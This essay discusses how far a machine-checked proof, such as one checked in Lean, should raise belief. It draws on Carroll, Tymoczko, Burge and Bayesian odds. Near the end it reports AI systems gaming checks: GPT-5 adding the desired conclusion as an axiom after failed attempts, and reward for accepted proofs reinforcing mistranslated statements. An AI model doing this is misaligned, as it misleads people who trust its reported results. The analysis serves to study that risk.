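The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows from them, and challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant another statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but does not accept that Z follows from A, B and C, so Achilles asks it to grant D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants D too, but months later, after more than a thousand such steps, it still has not accepted Z.

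*What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, an introduction to Carroll's dialogue by Abeles and Moktefi (2017), reports that nobody replied to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic. Readers usually take it to show that accepting a rule of inference is different from accepting another premise. The philosopher Peter Winch made the point by saying that a person who learns to infer "is learning to do something" (quoted on Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*).

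We can replay the dialogue with the three-line proof about the airline. Suppose a checker holds $\mathrm{Early}(c)$ and $\mathrm{Early}(c) \to \mathrm{Refund}(c)$ but has no rules of inference. It can't move to $\mathrm{Refund}(c)$. Adding the premise

$$\big(\mathrm{Early}(c) \land (\mathrm{Early}(c) \to \mathrm{Refund}(c))\big) \to \mathrm{Refund}(c)$$

doesn't help, because this is one more "if" statement and the checker still has no way to use it. A working checker has modus ponens in its program, so when it finds the two matching lines it accepts the third. It acts on the rule instead of consulting a statement of it.

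A formal proof can't compel anyone, person or machine, to accept its conclusion unless they already follow its rules. Any argument for modus ponens must itself use some rule. But this is no reason to prefer a human referee to Lean, because the referee also follows rules without having proved them from nothing. Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" also gives no reason to doubt a particular result, since the Tortoise never suggests that the two sides of the triangle might be unequal.

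Whether a particular kernel follows its rules correctly is a different question, and evidence can help answer it. Harvey Abramson asked in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* who would verify the verifier, then the verifier's verifier, "and so on, ad infinitum". That series also has no end, but it makes progress, whereas Achilles' new premises bring him no closer to Z. A second kernel written from scratch might catch a bug in the first, and a proof that the second is consistent rules out more mistakes.

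### Experiment, testimony or authority

In 1976 Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which Kempe had failed to prove, by having a computer work through nearly two thousand cases. They acknowledged that nobody could check the proof without a computer. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed what mathematical knowledge is. A mathematician can survey an ordinary proof from beginning to end, but to believe the four-colour theorem, mathematicians had to believe that a machine had worked properly. Tymoczko thought this was much like trusting the result of an experiment, and concluded that part of mathematics had become empirical.

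Tymoczko's critics answered that mathematical proof had always depended on empirical evidence. Someone who works through a long calculation on paper relies on memory, legible handwriting and their own record of getting sums right. The critics are persuasive about the principle, but Tymoczko had noticed a real difference in the quality of the evidence. Appel and Haken wrote their program for one theorem, the four-colour theorem, and few people were in a position to find its mistakes. The theorem now has a formal proof, which Hales lists among the milestones of formalization. Belief in the theorem still depends on machines, but now on a general-purpose checker with a much longer track record.

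Tyler Burge defended the opposite view in 1998, in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds*. He held that we are entitled to accept what other people present as true, without first showing that they are reliable, unless we have reason to doubt it. He extended this to computers. A reader has to look at the screen to learn that a theorem is proved, but on his view looking is only how the reader receives the message, not part of the grounds for believing it. Knowledge from a computer proof can then be *a priori*, meaning that it doesn't rest on observation.

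Burge's entitlement lapses when there is a reason for doubt, as there often is. A reader who knows that a company trained its model to get proofs accepted has a reason to doubt the model's account of what it has proved. In July 2026, bugs in Lean's kernel gave readers a reason to doubt the kernel as well. They then needed evidence that the bugs were fixed and that the proof didn't depend on them. They could still know the theorem, but no longer *a priori*, because that evidence came from observation.

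Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, sets a stricter standard for knowledge in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes claims that Lean has checked, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Following Descartes, he holds that he doesn't know a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. He also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every step. Lean performs the sceptic's role mechanically, but its certificate shows only that the proof passed. For Friedman, this lacks the understanding a person gains by taking part in the dialogue. For example, anyone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon sees why it can't.

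By this standard Friedman presumably doesn't know many of the published theorems he uses either, since few mathematicians have worked through every result they cite. So any lack of knowledge isn't peculiar to Lean. Anyone with the files and a large enough computer can rerun a Lean proof, try another kernel or examine a single step, so Lean isn't an "authority" in the sense of a source we can't question. But Friedman's description is fair for a reader who does none of this, because that reader is relying on other people's reports that the check took place.

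Hales cares about the reliability of mathematics. Part of his case for Lean concerns its foundations, which differ from the set theory that most mathematicians learn. He cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner showed how to translate standard set theory into a system like Lean's, so mathematicians lose nothing by moving to Lean. Hales also acknowledges Lean's problems. DeMillo and Lipton take the phrase "summer of Lean soundness bugs" from his post, although they credit it to Terence Tao, on whose blog it appeared.

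Hales and Friedman disagree less than it seems. A source can be right almost every time without its users understanding why. Whether to call the resulting belief "knowledge" depends mostly on how much understanding the word should require. Either way, a reader deciding whether to rely on a theorem needs to know how often its source is wrong.

### How far a pass should change a belief

If several up-to-date kernels accept a proof and it uses only Lean's standard axioms, a reader can be almost certain that the formal statement is a theorem. How certain to be of the claim in ordinary language is a separate matter. Bayes' rule shows what it depends on:

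$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{false})}.$$

A false claim can pass a machine check only if the formal statement doesn't capture the claim, an axiom is false, or the checker accepts an invalid proof.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks a conjecture is as likely to be true as false, and that an AI system would find an accepted proof 60% of the time if it were true. Suppose also that experts wrote the formal statement years ago and others have used its definitions since, so a false conjecture would get an accepted proof only 0.1% of the time. An accepted proof then multiplies the odds that the conjecture is true by 600, and the reader should be 99.8% confident. If the AI system wrote the statement and nobody has read it,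 a false conjecture might get an accepted proof 20% of the time. An accepted proof would then multiply the odds by only 3, and the reader should be 75% confident.

De Millo and colleagues wrote in 1979 that checking a program against a specification has value only if people derived the two independently. This is too strong, because a check can still catch a bad step when one author wrote both. But if that author has misunderstood the problem, the specification and the program may contain the same misunderstanding, and the check won't reveal it.

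Rewarding the producer for passing the proof checker makes a misleading pass more likely, even if nobody intends to deceive. Suppose each attempt to formalize a false claim has an independent 1% chance of introducing a slip that makes the formal statement provable. If the producer keeps trying and publishes the first version that passes, the risk of a misleading pass within 100 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Training that rewards accepted proofs can have a similar effect, because it reinforces whatever got a proof accepted, including a mistranslation of the claim.

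The experiments with solvers and Lean partly support this. When VeriCoT returned the problems it found to the model, more arguments passed but accuracy barely changed. After failed attempts at a proof, GPT-5 sometimes added the conclusion as an axiom. In both cases the system could change what was being checked. If someone else sets the statement and axioms in advance, further attempts can't introduce a mistranslation, and a false claim can pass only if the statement was already wrong or the checker has a bug.

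The Riemann proof deserves a lot of confidence, even though Anthropic had every incentive to succeed, because experts had fixed the formal statement before the proof existed and independent kernels accepted the proof. The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on thousands of lines that few people have read, but mathematicians already believed the theorem because of the older human proof, so their confidence depended less on the Lean check. A new conjecture whose definitions an AI system wrote last week has neither a statement fixed in advance by experts nor an older human proof. Until someone who knows the subject has read those definitions, a reader should treat the claim as the producer's word, with better evidence than usual that the steps are right.
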